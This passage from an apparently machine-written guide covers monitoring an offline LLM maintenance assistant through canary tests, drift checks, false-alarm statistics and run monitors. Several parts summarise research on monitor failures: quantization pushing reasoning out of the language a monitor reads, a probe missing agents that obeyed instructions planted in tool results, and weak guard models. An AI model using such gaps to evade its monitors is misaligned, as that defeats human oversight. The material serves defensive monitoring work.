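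The tablet could check a random sample of ordinary questions. If 10% of them are unstable and the tablet tests one at random each day, it has a 96% chance of finding at least one unstable question in 30 days (1 − 0.9³⁰). Testing only questions that look suspicious would give a misleading estimate of how common unstable questions are.

The rest can wait until the tablet is idle and charging. It could then repeat the day's ten questions in five wordings each, which would take about 18 minutes at 22 seconds per answer. The software should replay the passages and sensor readings from the trace, since a live sensor would give new values. It must also block the work-order tool so that the test doesn't create real orders. Tests with scripted objections and altered manuals should also run in these sessions, where they can't confuse a technician. The results come too late to prevent that day's mistakes,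 but the tablet can warn the technician the next morning about any answer that changed.

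## Consistency across updates, compressed versions and devices

A rewording test compares answers from one version of the assistant on one tablet. But the technician can also get different answers to the same question in March and June because the software or hardware running the assistant has changed.

| What changes | How it could change the answer about the bearing |
|---|---|
| Weights | The supplier releases a new version of the model, which misreads a table in the manual. |
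| Quantization | The developer moves from 8 bits per weight to 4 to save memory, and some close decisions go the other way. |
| Runtime or chip | New software for running the model, or a tablet with another processor, rounds numbers differently. |
| Document index | The depot rebuilds the index, and the search returns different passages. |
| System prompt (the developer's standing instructions) | The developer adds "keep answers short", and the assistant stops mentioning the cold-start limit. |
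| Memory | The assistant keeps notes from past conversations, including a remark that pump 3 "always runs hot". |

Drift is a change in behaviour over time that nobody intended or recorded. If a new edition of the manual lowers the bearing's limit from 80 °C to 70 °C and the assistant starts saying 70 °C, the change is intended. If the same update also stops the assistant from finding the bolt torque, that change is drift. To tell the two apart later, the developer should write down before each update which answers ought to change.

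A model that hasn't changed can still become wrong when the equipment it describes changes. If a mechanic fits a bearing with a lower limit, the assistant will keep giving its old answer, which is now incorrect. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) note in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* that a model's performance can decline as its data change, even while processor and memory use look normal. Comparing the assistant's current answers with its past ones won't reveal the error either, because they are the same, so someone has to check that the manual still matches the pump.

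### Why one fleet runs many versions

A company that runs a model on its own servers can replace it for everyone at once, but local devices update at different times, depending on when they have a connection and whether their owners allow it. As tianpan.co's *The On-Device LLM Problem Nobody Talks About* points out, someone who last updated an app three months ago is still running the model from that time.

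The parts can also arrive separately. An app store might deliver the weights and the runtime, while the system prompt comes from a server and the document index from a depot. Three versions of the model, two system prompts and two editions of the manual make 12 possible combinations, some of which the developer may never have tested. A new model combined with an old adapter (a small set of extra weights trained for a particular job) may give wrong answers without any error message.

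The model version may also vary by phone. An Android app that relies on Gemini Nano gets the third version on a Pixel 10 and possibly a different one on another phone.

An average across the fleet can hide a bad combination on a few devices. The post from tianpan.co recommends giving the whole combination a single version number, testing the parts together before releasing any of them, and recording the number with the usage data. The post is one engineer's account and gives no sources for its statistics, but the advice is sound. If every trace from the maintenance tablets includes this number, the operator can compare the combinations instead of averaging over them.

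### How rounding changes an answer

Quantization slightly changes the probability the model gives each possible next token. The most likely token usually stays the same. But if "80" has a probability of 41% and "90" has 40%, a tiny shift can make "90" more likely. The model will then write "90" and continue the answer to match.

*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) divides the way compression changes a model's answers into three stages: the token probabilities move, some token choices change, and those choices lead to different answers. A benchmark's accuracy score combines all three. Across 802 compressed or otherwise altered configurations, far fewer token choices changed than was mathematically possible given how much the probabilities moved.

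As with rewordings, accuracy can stay the same while many individual answers change. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) shows that if two versions of a model each get a share α of the questions right, the share that both get right can be anywhere from 2α − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) to α. At 80% accuracy, the overlap could be as low as 60%. The new version would then get 20% of the questions newly wrong and a different 20% newly right, so 40% of the grades would have changed with no effect on accuracy.

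Their measurements are harder to interpret. On one set of science questions, a 3-billion-parameter model lost 11 points between the original and 8-bit versions, but less than 1 point between the 8-bit and 4-bit versions. Something besides quantization, perhaps the scoring software, probably changed between the original and 8-bit tests.

### Changed answers in quantized models

*One Model, Two Precisions* (Khan and T, 2026) tested two small Qwen3 models at several precisions on 8,398 multiple-choice questions. The table compares each version's answers with those of the 8-bit version. An answer counts as changed if the model picked a different option, whether or not either option was right.

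| Bits per weight | 0.6 billion parameters: accuracy | Answers changed | 1.7 billion parameters: accuracy | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 49.5% | – | 67.5% | – |
| 6 | 49.8% | 15.8% | 67.6% | 9.8% |
| 5 | 47.3% | 32.4% | 65.1% | 18.5% |
| 4 | 39.6% | 44.0% | 60.8% | 27.8% |

At 6 bits, both models were as accurate as before, but the smaller one changed almost one answer in six. Even reducing it from 16 bits to 8 changed 5% of its answers. The losses at 4 bits are probably larger than a developer would see with a good 4-bit file, because Khan and T simulated the simplest kind of rounding and the models are very small.

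A developer could use these disagreements as a check by keeping a second, more compressed copy of the model on the tablet and withholding answers on which the two differ. On the 0.6-billion-parameter model, the best score of this kind detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.684, compared with 0.682 for the uncertainty in the model's own probabilities, which requires no second copy. Asking the 8-bit model again with the options in a different order did better, at 0.732.

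In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) studied quantized models, including versions of the 2024 model Llama-3.1-8B. They ran about 25,000 benchmark questions on servers and counted how often a grade changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. This count leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another.

| What changed | Grades changed | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
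|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a second run) | 1.3% | 0.0 |
| The software that runs the model | 2.8% | +0.1 |
| The type of graphics card | 2.7% | +0.1 |
| An 8-bit version of the model | 8.7% | 0.0 |
| An 8-bit cache and attention calculation | 9.0% | −0.8 |
| A 4-bit version of the model | 12.6% | −1.7 |

The two 8-bit changes altered almost the same share of grades, but only the cache change made the model measurably worse. A high rate of changed answers is therefore a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove that the model has got worse.

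Compression doesn't always change so much. In *BEFORE THE FLIP*, by Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026), quantizing a model that answers questions about images to 4 bits changed 265 of 9,000 answers, or 2.9%. But the model's yes-or-no scores could shift towards those it gave when the researchers replaced the image with an average one. Developers who can read these scores should store them with the answers, since the scores may shift before any answer changes.

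### A change in the language of the reasoning

A test that compares every answer can still miss a change in how the model reaches those answers. In *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, Shafique and Marchisio (August 2026) gave open reasoning models mathematics problems in eight languages, told them to think and answer in the language of the question, and used software to detect the language of the reasoning. They repeated the test on two 7-billion-parameter models compressed with three common 4-bit quantization methods (GPTQ, AWQ and AutoRound).

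| Model, language and method | Accuracy before and after | Reasoning in the requested language before and after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Russian, AutoRound | 37.6% → 40.2% | 88.9% → 63.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Russian, AWQ | 37.6% → 34.8% | 88.9% → 86.6% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think, Chinese, GPTQ | 54.0% → 49.3% | 11.3% → 44.2% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think, Chinese, AutoRound | 54.0% → 51.5% | 11.3% → 11.6% |

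The Russian version of the DeepSeek model was most accurate with AutoRound, but it often stopped reasoning in Russian. Choosing a compression method by accuracy alone could therefore disable a monitor trained on Russian reasoning text. The OLMo model instead followed the instruction more often but solved fewer problems.

The table includes two of the three largest shifts the researchers found in these two models. In English, both models kept to the requested language at least 99.7% of the time in every version, so a developer who tests only in English would see no problem. Because the models used random sampling, the small rise in Russian accuracy could be partly chance, but the fall in Russian reasoning is far larger than the variation between runs. The experiments ran on server hardware, though the weights would be just as compressed on a tablet.

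### The same model on another chip

Shin (2026), in *Is INT8 Portable?*, ran the same 8-bit image classifier on several kinds of hardware and compared its predictions for 1,000 inputs. The predictions on a Raspberry Pi 5 and an NVIDIA Jetson board matched for all 1,000, because both devices used the same low-level routine for integer arithmetic. The predictions on the Pi and a desktop computer with an Intel processor matched for only 958, although accuracy was about the same on both. When the classifier ran at 32 bits, its predictions matched on every pair of devices tested.

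Shin also found a much worse failure on a Qualcomm neural processor of a type used in phones and vehicles. The processor did not apply the settings that came with the quantized model, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 75% to 0.5%. The model still compiled and ran without an error message, so a developer who had tested only on a laptop would not have noticed the failure before shipping.

Language models are more sensitive in one respect, because each token affects the ones after it. In *The Integer Alibi*, Chen (2026) ran an 8-bit Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters on one graphics card and replaced one multiplication routine with another. With either routine, the model reproduced its output exactly after a restart, but none of the 64 outputs in the largest test matched between the two routines. The integer sums were identical, and the differences came from scaling and rounding them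 afterwards. Token choices changed mostly where the two most likely tokens had nearly equal scores.

Chen compared the exact text, so two outputs that gave the same bearing limit counted as different if a single word differed. Kübler and colleagues' rates of about 3% for new software or a new graphics card are a better guide to changes in substance. But effects can be larger. Chen cites research in which replacing the whole runtime moved benchmark scores by up to double digits. Kübler and colleagues saw a 4-bit version of a 70-billion-parameter model fall from 57% to 18%, apparently because of a bug in the runtime, since the same weights did much better in other software.

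Neither Chen nor Kübler and colleagues ran a language model on more than one kind of edge device, so a developer who supports three tablets has to test on all three.

### Building a canary set

A canary set is a fixed list of test questions that the developer runs again at intervals to detect changes in behaviour. For the maintenance assistant, the method has five steps:

1. Choose the items. Take common questions from real traces, and add rare but important ones, such as a request for a pump that doesn't exist. Cover every tool and language the assistant uses, and write down the correct answers.
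2. Fix the decoding. Turn off random sampling so that the model always picks the most likely token, and keep the length limit the same. Start each question in a new session.
3. Store the answers, along with the passages, the tool calls and the version of every part. Do this twice to see how many answers change when nothing else has.
4. Rerun the set after each change. Also rerun it on a schedule, because nobody may have recorded the change that matters.
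5. Compare the results item by item. Code can match numbers, units and tool arguments, and a person can read the answers that remain unclear.

Some questions are more useful than others for detecting changes. Kübler and colleagues ran one benchmark ten times with a little random sampling and found that 5,604 of its 12,032 questions received the same grade every time. Removing these would have nearly halved the work while keeping 86% of the changes that a 4-bit version later caused. The developer should still keep a few easy questions for which a wrong answer would have serious consequences, such as the one about the bearing's limit, because a broken runtime can cause errors on those too.

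Random sampling can hide the effect of an update. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) compares judges' labels for replies to 562 prompts. With sampling on, the labels differed on 18.9% of the prompts between two runs of the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and on 19.4% between a run of the original and a run of the 4-bit version. With sampling off, rerunning the same weights changed nothing. Most of the 8-bit version's replies were still worded differently from the original's, but only 3–10% of the labels changed, so a canary test should compare the substance of the answers rather than the exact text.

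When answers change, the developer can find the cause by changing one part at a time. Replaying the stored passages tests the model without the search, and rerunning the search tests the new index. Running the questions with and without the assistant's saved notes shows how those notes affect the answers.

At the Raspberry Pi's 22 seconds and 174 joules per question, 200 items would take about 73 minutes and use a third of the tablet's battery. It makes sense to run the full set at the depot on one tablet of each kind, and a shorter set on the others while they charge. An app that uses a phone's built-in model could run a short set whenever the operating system changes, since the phone's maker may replace the model without any action by the app's developer.

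### Comparing 200 answers before and after an update

Suppose the assistant answers 160 of 200 canary questions correctly before an update. After the update, it gets 18 of those 160 wrong and correctly answers 6 of the 40 it had missed.

| | Right after the update | Wrong after the update | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 142 | 18 | 160 |
| Wrong before | 6 | 34 | 40 |
| Total | 148 | 52 | 200 |

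Accuracy has fallen from 80% to 74%. To judge whether this could be chance, the developer can apply the exact McNemar test, which uses only the 24 items whose grade changed. If the update had no overall effect on accuracy, each of these items would be equally likely to change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The chance that 18 or more of the 24 would change from right to wrong is then about 0.011. Including equally lopsided results in the other direction doubles this to about 0.02, so the drop is probably real.

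Kübler and colleagues recommend the one-sided p-value, 0.011, when the developer only wants to know whether the model has become worse. They also stress that the comparison has to be item by item. Treating the two scores as if they came from separate sets of 200 questions would give a two-sided p-value of about 0.15, and the drop would look like chance variation.

Now suppose that 12 answers become wrong and 12 become right. Accuracy is still 80%, so the test finds no deterioration, but 24 of the 200 grades, or 12%, have changed. If sampling is off and the baseline repeats itself exactly, these changes show a real difference in behaviour. The developer should read all 12 newly wrong answers before releasing the update, because 12 better answers about paint and part numbers don't make up for a wrong answer about the bearing's limit.

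### Missed faults and false alarms

A canary set can't reveal faults on questions it doesn't cover, and like any sample of answers, it can easily miss rare faults. Small drops are also hard to confirm. If an update breaks four canaries and repairs none, the one-sided p-value is 0.06. For the most dangerous questions, the developer should therefore investigate every new wrong answer, whether or not the drop is statistically significant.

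Comparing each version only with the previous one can miss a slow decline. Five updates that each lower the score by 2 points might all pass, even though the total drop is 10 points. The developer should also compare each new version with the original, after removing or correcting any items whose right answer has changed. Otherwise, an assistant that correctly adopts the new bearing limit of 70 °C will appear to have become worse.

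Frequent testing makes false alarms more likely. With a threshold of 0.05, each harmless update has up to a 5% chance of raising one. Over 12 harmless monthly updates, the chance of at least one false alarm is up to 46% (1 − 0.95¹²). Dividing the threshold by the number of planned tests keeps this chance at or below 5%, but it lowers the threshold for each test to about 0.004, and the fall from 80% to 74% would no longer count as significant. A practical compromise is to keep the 0.05 threshold for a first warning and then confirm it on a fresh set of questions.

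Splitting the canaries into groups, such as tool calls and manual questions, also adds tests, but it can be worthwhile because a fault in one group may not show in the total. When Kübler and colleagues stored only the weights of Llama-3.1-8B at 8 bits, the pooled test was not significant (p = 0.21), but a test for the largest drop in any one benchmark was (p = 0.014). They suggest running both tests and a third that combines the p-values of all the groups, and raising an alarm if any of the three tests gives a p-value below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.05 for each test, the false alarm rate can be as high as 15%.

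It is much less certain how often such tests catch real faults after release. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool. Only nine had evaluated it in live use, and 45 reported no formal evaluation. A developer can get some evidence before release by deliberately introducing a fault on a test tablet, such as an old index or the wrong adapter, and checking whether the canary set raises an alarm.

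## Running the checks together on one device

All these checks share the maintenance tablet's one processor and battery, and a single technician has to deal with the alarms. A workable plan is to run the fastest checks on every query, keep slower ones for answers that could cause damage, and leave repeated runs until the tablet is idle.

### A plan for the maintenance assistant

The table separates published measurements from estimates for the tablet. The estimates assume the tablet performs like a Raspberry Pi 5 running a 3-billion-parameter model with three retrieved passages. The Pi figures come from Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, the classifier's speed from Advani, and the timings for tool rules and receipts from AgentSpec and Basu. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) measured how much reading one layer's activations slowed a 7-billion-parameter model.

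| When | Check | What it can catch | What it misses | Published measurement | Estimate for the tablet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every query | Retrieval gate and output validator | Questions outside the manual; replies with no answer in them | A wrong figure copied from the right page | 0.7 s for a search that the assistant needs anyway | No extra delay |
| Every query | Tool rules and comparison with the tool log | Forbidden calls, invented readings, an order for a pump other than the one named | The wrong pump when the technician gave no number | 1–3 ms per rule, 12 ms for receipts | Under 0.1 s |
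| Every reasoning trace | Small text classifier | Traces that resemble known flawed ones | One wrong number in fluent text | 5–10 ms | Under 0.1 s |
| Every reasoning trace | Probe on one layer | Errors like those in its training data | Unfamiliar kinds of error | No measurable delay | Under 0.1 s |
| Safety limits and work orders | Entailment check | Claims that the passages don't support | False passages | 2.1–2.4 s | 17–19 J |
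| Work orders | Two extra wordings | Unstable answers | Errors that survive rewording | 22 s and 174 J per answer | 44 s and 348 J |
| Idle | Five wordings of each question | Unstable answers | Errors that survive rewording | 22 s and 174 J per answer | 110 s and 870 J per question |
| Idle, and after each update | 200 canary questions | Changed answers to those questions | Faults the questions don't cover | 22 s and 174 J per answer | 73 minutes and 34,800 J |

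Even the "measured" energy figures are estimates from the Pi's own power sensors. Gao timed reading the activations but not running the probe, though a probe on one layer needs very little computation. The entailment classifier on the Pi barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, so the developer should replace it with a detector trained for this task, such as TinyLettuce, and time that on the tablet.

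Suppose the technician asks ten questions a day, of which three concern a safety limit and one of those three leads to a work order. Answering all ten takes 220 seconds and 1,740 joules. Three entailment checks and two extra wordings add about 51 seconds and 406 joules, an increase of about 23% in both time and energy. Rerunning all ten questions in five wordings while the tablet charges takes 8,700 joules, five times the energy used for the day's answers.

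The developer should allow some margin, because the wording of a question also affects how long the model takes to answer. In tests of a 2-billion-parameter model reported in *How Do Prompt Variations Affect Energy Consumption in On-Device LLMs?* (2026), differently worded prompts took between 62 and 72 seconds, mainly because the replies differed in length.

Memory can run out even when the model fits at first. On the Pi, the server software for the 3-billion-parameter model used 3.8 GiB after one question but up to 9.4 GiB later in the run. A cache of earlier prompts may have been responsible, though Feretzakis and Papaspyridis didn't isolate the cause. A tablet with 8 GB would need a limit on that cache to leave room for any checks.

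Heat can also change how a device behaves in the field. In Heavybit's *Why On-Device Inference Needs Custom Observability*, Chris Karani, who is building a monitoring product for phones, describes an app that worked in the developers' own tests but misidentified plants for its users. He attributes the errors to hot weather. This is a vendor's anecdote, but recording temperature and free memory with each trace adds almost no overhead, and it would also show whether a check timed out because the tablet was hot. For a work order, the software should treat an unfinished check as failed. For an ordinary question, it could show the answer and state that the check didn't finish.

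The plan leaves out the small "guard" models that developers sell or publish as general safety filters. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tested whether monitors could predict that a series of harmless-looking steps was leading to an unethical action. Three guard models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters had average F1 scores of 0.18 to 0.26, while people scored 0.91. Flagging every series would have scored 0.67. These models may still recognize openly harmful text, but a rule that limits which orders the assistant can create is a better safeguard for the pumps.

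The tablet can also use idle time to grade the day's traces with a language model. *RAGAL* (2026) describes a fully local technical-support assistant at a government agency. Its developers found slow batch grading practical on modest hardware. Human auditors judged about 76% of the grades sound and found the highest and lowest grades unreliable, but the grading still helped the developers find a fault in how the software split up documents. A model with this error rate can suggest which traces a person should read first, but it shouldn't decide which answers were wrong.

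### Fewer errors mean less precise alarms

On its test data, 88% of the traces that Advani's text classifier flagged were flawed (its precision), and it flagged 87% of the flawed traces (its recall). The precision applies only to data with the same share of flawed traces. About 58% of the correct answers in the study rested on flawed reasoning, but the classifier's test data also included wrong answers, so we assume that 60% of all the traces were flawed.

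Of 1,000 such traces, 600 are flawed and the classifier catches 522 of them (600 × 0.87). Its precision of 0.88 means that it also flags about 71 of the 400 sound traces, a false alarm rate of 17.8%. Suppose this rate and the recall stay the same on the tablet, where flawed traces are rarer.

| Share of traces that are flawed | Flawed traces caught, per 1,000 | Sound traces flagged, per 1,000 | Precision |
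|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 522 | 71 | 88% |
| 20% | 174 | 142 | 55% |
| 5% | 44 | 169 | 20% |
| 1% | 9 | 176 | 5% |

At 5%, four out of five alarms are false. This assumes that the share in the test data was 60%. Precision on the tablet would be 28% if that share was 50% and 14% if it was 70%, so it is low in every case.

With ten queries a day, a technician would see about 64 alarms a month, of which 13 would be real. That is too many interruptions for the technician, but an engineer at the depot could manage to read that many flagged traces, and would otherwise have to read 300 to find the 15 flawed ones. The classifier's flags should therefore go in the log.

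False alarms add up across checks, as they do across monthly canary tests. If five checks each flag 5% of good answers and their false alarms are independent, 23% of good answers will trigger at least one check (1 − 0.95⁵). Gao shows that the same happens when one check runs repeatedly. A monitor with a 5% false alarm rate at each step will stop 40% of sound ten-step runs if its errors are independent. The developer should therefore set one false alarm limit that covers all the interrupting checks over a whole run.

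### Setting a threshold for stopping a run

A monitor that follows a run needs a rule for when to stop it. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) studies a very simple one. A separate model scores the text after each step, with higher scores meaning safer text, and the software raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a fixed threshold. This rule is often called the CRC Monitor, after conformal risk control, the statistical method that sets the threshold.

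To set the threshold, the developer collects n runs that people have confirmed as sound and records the lowest score in each. A threshold that would stop k of these runs has a measured false alarm rate of k/n. New runs may score slightly lower by chance, so the developer uses (k + 1)/(n + 1) instead and picks the highest threshold that keeps this figure within the limit.

With 99 sound runs and a limit of 5%, (k + 1)/100 can be at most 0.05, so the largest allowed k is 4 and the threshold is the fifth-lowest of the 99 recorded scores. Essentially the same calculation set the retrieval gate's threshold. With fewer than 19 sound runs, even k = 0 gives a value above the limit, so no useful threshold exists.

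Like the gate's guarantee, the 5% limit holds only on average over possible calibration sets. Schirmer and colleagues also tested a stricter version that keeps the false alarm rate within the limit for, say, 95% of possible sets, but this requires more data. Gao calculates that a 5% limit then takes at least 59 independent sound runs. If more than 5% of sound runs scored beyond the threshold, the chance that none of 59 did would be less than 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%.

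More elaborate monitors use the whole history of scores. One, called e-valuator, compares how likely the scores so far would be in a failed run and in a successful one, and raises an alarm when the ratio gets high enough. For a 5% limit, the basic version requires a ratio of 20 (1/0.05). Developers have to train a separate estimator for each step, so they need enough calibration runs of every length.

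Schirmer and colleagues compared the two approaches on mathematics solutions and on conversations with harmful content. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a summary of their work, gives approximate results for a false alarm limit of 20%.

| Test | Bad runs caught: one threshold | Bad runs caught: score history | Share of the run before the alarm: one threshold | Share of the run before the alarm: score history |
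|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics by Mistral-7B | 80% | 80% | 35% | 40% |
| Mathematics by Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 76% | 40% | 49% |
| Harmful replies (FineHarm) | 99.5% | 99.5% | 14% | 14% |
| Attempts to provoke harmful replies (Anthropic Red Teaming) | 32% | 54% | 26% | 55% |

The single threshold did about as well as the history method on three of the four tests and usually raised alarms earlier, which saves computation on a slow device. On the fourth, it missed many conversations that the history method caught. In the mathematics test with Mistral-7B, one version of e-valuator exceeded the permitted false alarm rate at the two strictest limits.

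A 20% false-alarm limit is far too loose for the tablet. If 5% of runs are bad, and a monitor catches 80% of them but also stops 20% of good runs, only 17% of its alarms will be correct. Stricter limits would lower the detection rates.

The quality of the score matters more than the stopping rule. For mathematics, the scores came from a 7-billion-parameter model trained to judge individual steps, which wouldn't fit comfortably on a device beside the assistant. Schirmer and colleagues also tried a score that needs no second model, the lowest probability the answering model gave to any token in the step. With a limit of about 30%, the trained model's scores caught over 90% of the wrong solutions, while the token probabilities caught only about half.

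The guarantee also depends on several conditions:

- As with the gate, the calibration runs must resemble future ones, so the developer has to recalibrate when the model or the manual changes.
- People have to label the runs correctly. If 80% of the assistant's runs are sound, the developer has to check about 124 to find 99 sound ones.
- The runs need to be about different matters. Asking one question in 99 wordings doesn't provide 99 independent runs.
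- The limit covers false alarms only. A monitor can meet it and catch nothing. The developer can instead set a limit on missed errors, but then has to accept whatever false alarm rate results.

In one of Gao's experiments, an agent read a tool result containing planted instructions, and a probe predicted whether the agent would carry them out. The probe's AUROC was 0.92, but at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once in ten attempts. Two other monitors had thresholds meant to allow at most 10% false alarms, but their actual rates were 19% and 20%, presumably because the test tasks differed from the calibration tasks.

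Probes did better in other tests. A monitor that combined activations with the text had an AUROC of 0.96 for recognizing high-stakes requests and caught 64% of them at the 5% setting. In a test of web-browsing agents, Gao had only 23 independent sound cases for calibration and did not set a threshold, which is also the right choice for a developer with so few cases.

An average false-alarm rate can also hide a much higher rate on one kind of task. One of Gao's monitors raised false alarms in 2.7% of all cases but in 14% of those that used the chat tool Slack. Similarly, a monitor on the tablet could meet its overall limit while stopping a large share of legitimate questions about one unusual pump.

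Before calibrating anything, a developer can check whether a target risk is realistic by working out the minimum share of answers a monitor would have to withhold, as *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) recommends. If 20% of answers are wrong and the target risk is 5%, even a perfect monitor has to withhold about 158 of every 1,000 answers, leaving 42 wrong ones among the remaining 842.

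### Why checks fail together

Running two checks helps most when they make different mistakes. Suppose each misses 20% of bad answers. If the misses are unrelated, 4% of bad answers are missed by both (0.2²). More generally, the share that both miss is p² + ρp(1 − p), where p is the share that each check misses and ρ is the correlation between their misses. If the correlation is 0.5, both miss 12%. If it is 1, both miss the same 20%, so the second check catches no bad answers that the first missed.

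Correlated errors also limit how much a second check can reduce false alarms. At the 5% base rate, the text classifier flags about 213 of 1,000 traces, and 20% of those are flawed. If a second check with the same error rates read only those 213, and its mistakes were unrelated to the classifier's, 56% of the traces that both flagged would be flawed. If it made the same mistakes as the classifier, the figure would stay at 20%.

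Checks tend to fail together when they rely on the same model, document or piece of software.

| Shared fault | Checks that may all pass the bad answer | What could still catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The manual gives the wrong limit | Retrieval gate, span check, entailment check, rewordings | The manufacturer's data sheet or the plate on the pump |
| The sensor reads 10 °C too low | Comparison with the tool log, receipts | A second sensor or a handheld thermometer |
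| The model remembers a false fact | Rewordings, self-review, a compressed copy of the same model | The manual, or a model with different training |
| The software cuts off the start of long prompts | Any check that reads the shortened prompt | Canary questions with long prompts; a log of prompt lengths |

The poisoning experiment on the Raspberry Pi is the clearest example of the first row, because every check relied on the retrieved passages being true. Another check that used the same passages probably wouldn't have helped.

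The RAGAL developers encountered the problem in the last row. Nobody had set the parameter for the maximum prompt length, so for weeks the software silently cut off the beginning of every long prompt. The resulting failures looked just like a weak model's mistakes. A grader that used the same software with the same setting could have lost the same text.

Combining scores statistically doesn't remove the problem. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* found that, on new data, a combination of several scores could certify nothing that the best single score couldn't. The developer should therefore prefer an additional check that uses a different source of information, even if it's less accurate. For the bearing, asking the technician to read the gauge on the pump may help more than adding three language-model checks.

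The developer can estimate the correlation by inserting faults on a test tablet and recording which checks catch each one. If every fault that escapes the entailment check also escapes the rewording test, the developer can remove the rewording test.

### Responding to an alarm

An alarm can lead to anything from a line in a log to a blocked work order. The right response depends on how likely the alarm is to be correct, and on how much harm would come from acting on a false alarm or ignoring a real one.

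| Response | Cost if the alarm is false | Danger if the alarm is true | Suitable use on the tablet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log it | None for the technician | The technician acts on a bad answer | Flags from the text classifier |
| Add a caveat | Some doubt about a good answer | The technician ignores the warning | Oil grades and part numbers |
| Retry | About 22 seconds | The error returns, or gets past the monitor by luck | Malformed calls and empty replies |
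| Ask the technician | An interruption | The technician confirms a wrong guess | An unclear pump number |
| Abstain | The technician has to look up the answer | The technician may guess instead | An unsupported safety limit |
| Block the action | A necessary order is late | The text on the screen may still mislead | A work order that contradicts the question |
| Hand over to a server | Delay, and private data leaves the tablet | The server's model makes the same mistake | Doubtful answers at the depot |

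Let p be the chance that a flagged answer is wrong. Withholding the answer makes sense if p times the harm of showing a wrong answer exceeds (1 − p) times the harm of withholding a right one. If p is 20%, showing a wrong answer has to be more than four times as harmful as withholding a right one to justify withholding.

Suppose that looking something up by hand takes 10 minutes. Withholding an answer then wastes an expected 8 minutes (0.8 × 10). If a wrong bearing limit would lead to a day (480 minutes) of repairs, showing the answer wastes an expected 96 minutes (0.2 × 480), so the software should withhold it. If a wrong paint code would waste 15 minutes, showing it wastes an expected 3 minutes (0.2 × 15), so the software can show it with a caveat. The software should therefore respond to the same alarm differently depending on the question.

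Blocking isn't always the safe choice. If pump 3 is overheating and a false alarm blocks the work order, the pump may fail while the technician tries to get the order accepted. The software should always tell the technician that it has blocked an order and why, and offer a way to submit one by hand.

Retries need a limit. Suppose the model gets a question wrong every time and the monitor has an independent 20% chance of missing each wrong answer. If the software retries until an answer passes, up to three attempts in total, a wrong answer will reach the technician 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³), compared with 20% after one attempt. One retry is reasonable when the software can give the model the exact error, such as a missing field. For a doubtful fact, retrieving new passages or asking the technician would be better.

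When the assistant asks the technician a question, it should ask for information it lacks. Asking "Which pump do you mean?" can resolve an error, but a technician who doesn't know the limit will probably just say yes to "Is 90 °C correct?"

If the tablet is online, the software can hand a doubtful answer to a larger model. *CRC-Router* (2026) does something similar for medical findings. It estimates the risk of each finding, then accepts or escalates it based on a threshold. Conformal risk control sets a separate threshold for each type of finding. A developer could likewise set a stricter threshold for bearing limits than for paint codes. If the tablet is offline, the answer has to wait, so the tablet needs another response for anything urgent.

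### What to record and who can read it

A full trace can be the most sensitive file on a device. On a phone, it may combine a user's questions with passages from their messages, the names of their contacts and the results of every tool call. The maintenance tablet's traces contain less personal material, but an employer could use them to monitor staff, because they show what each technician didn't know and how long each job took.

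In the conference talk *Observability for LLMs*, TikTok engineer Munaf (2026) recommends keeping token counts, document identifiers, the versions of the model and prompt, and the reason each reply ended. He advises caution with the text of prompts and replies, and suggests sampling and redacting it when engineers need it for debugging. Karani's product has a "never log" list that includes prompts, chat transcripts, screenshots, contacts and addresses.

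Such records help find technical faults. A sudden rise in empty searches suggests a broken index, and a rise in replies that end at the length limit suggests loops. But the records wouldn't show that the technician asked about pump 3 and the model ordered work on pump 2. Investigating that mistake requires the question and the arguments of the call, and the nightly rewording tests require the question and the passages.

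The tablet could therefore keep full traces in encrypted storage for a limited period, perhaps until an engineer has reviewed them, and then keep only versions, scores and verdicts. Local storage doesn't settle the legal question. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis point out that data minimization under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, depends on how an organization processes data, not where.

An operator can use local logs to investigate one device fully, but can't learn anything from them about the rest of the fleet. There are several ways to learn about the other devices.

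With user-approved reports, the technician sees a trace, removes anything private and chooses whether to send it. The operator gets detailed evidence with clear consent, but only about errors that somebody noticed. A technician who believes a wrong bearing limit won't report it, so the number of reports is a poor measure of the true error rate. Also sending a random sample of traces, with the technicians' agreement, would give a better estimate.

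Privacy-preserving aggregation can estimate rates across many devices without revealing much about any one of them. In randomized response, one of the simplest methods, each tablet sends a yes-or-no result, such as whether it failed a rewording test this month. Its software first flips a virtual coin, then sends the true result on heads and a random yes or no on tails.

If a share π of the tablets had a failure, the expected share of yes reports is π/2 + 1/4. When 30% of the tablets report yes, the operator can infer that about 10% had a failure, but can't tell which ones, because most of the yes reports came from random answers. This noise makes the method suitable only for large fleets, since the estimate has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points with 1,000 tablets and about 40 with 20. The software must also reuse its coin flips when it reports the same fact again, because averaging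 many reports with new flips would reveal the truth.

Secure aggregation instead uses cryptography to let a server compute a total without seeing the individual reports. The total is exact, so the method also works for smaller fleets. However, neither method can identify the single tablet that has lost its manual. The tablet has to detect that fault itself and warn its user, or someone has to look at its log.

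### Record-keeping under the EU AI Act

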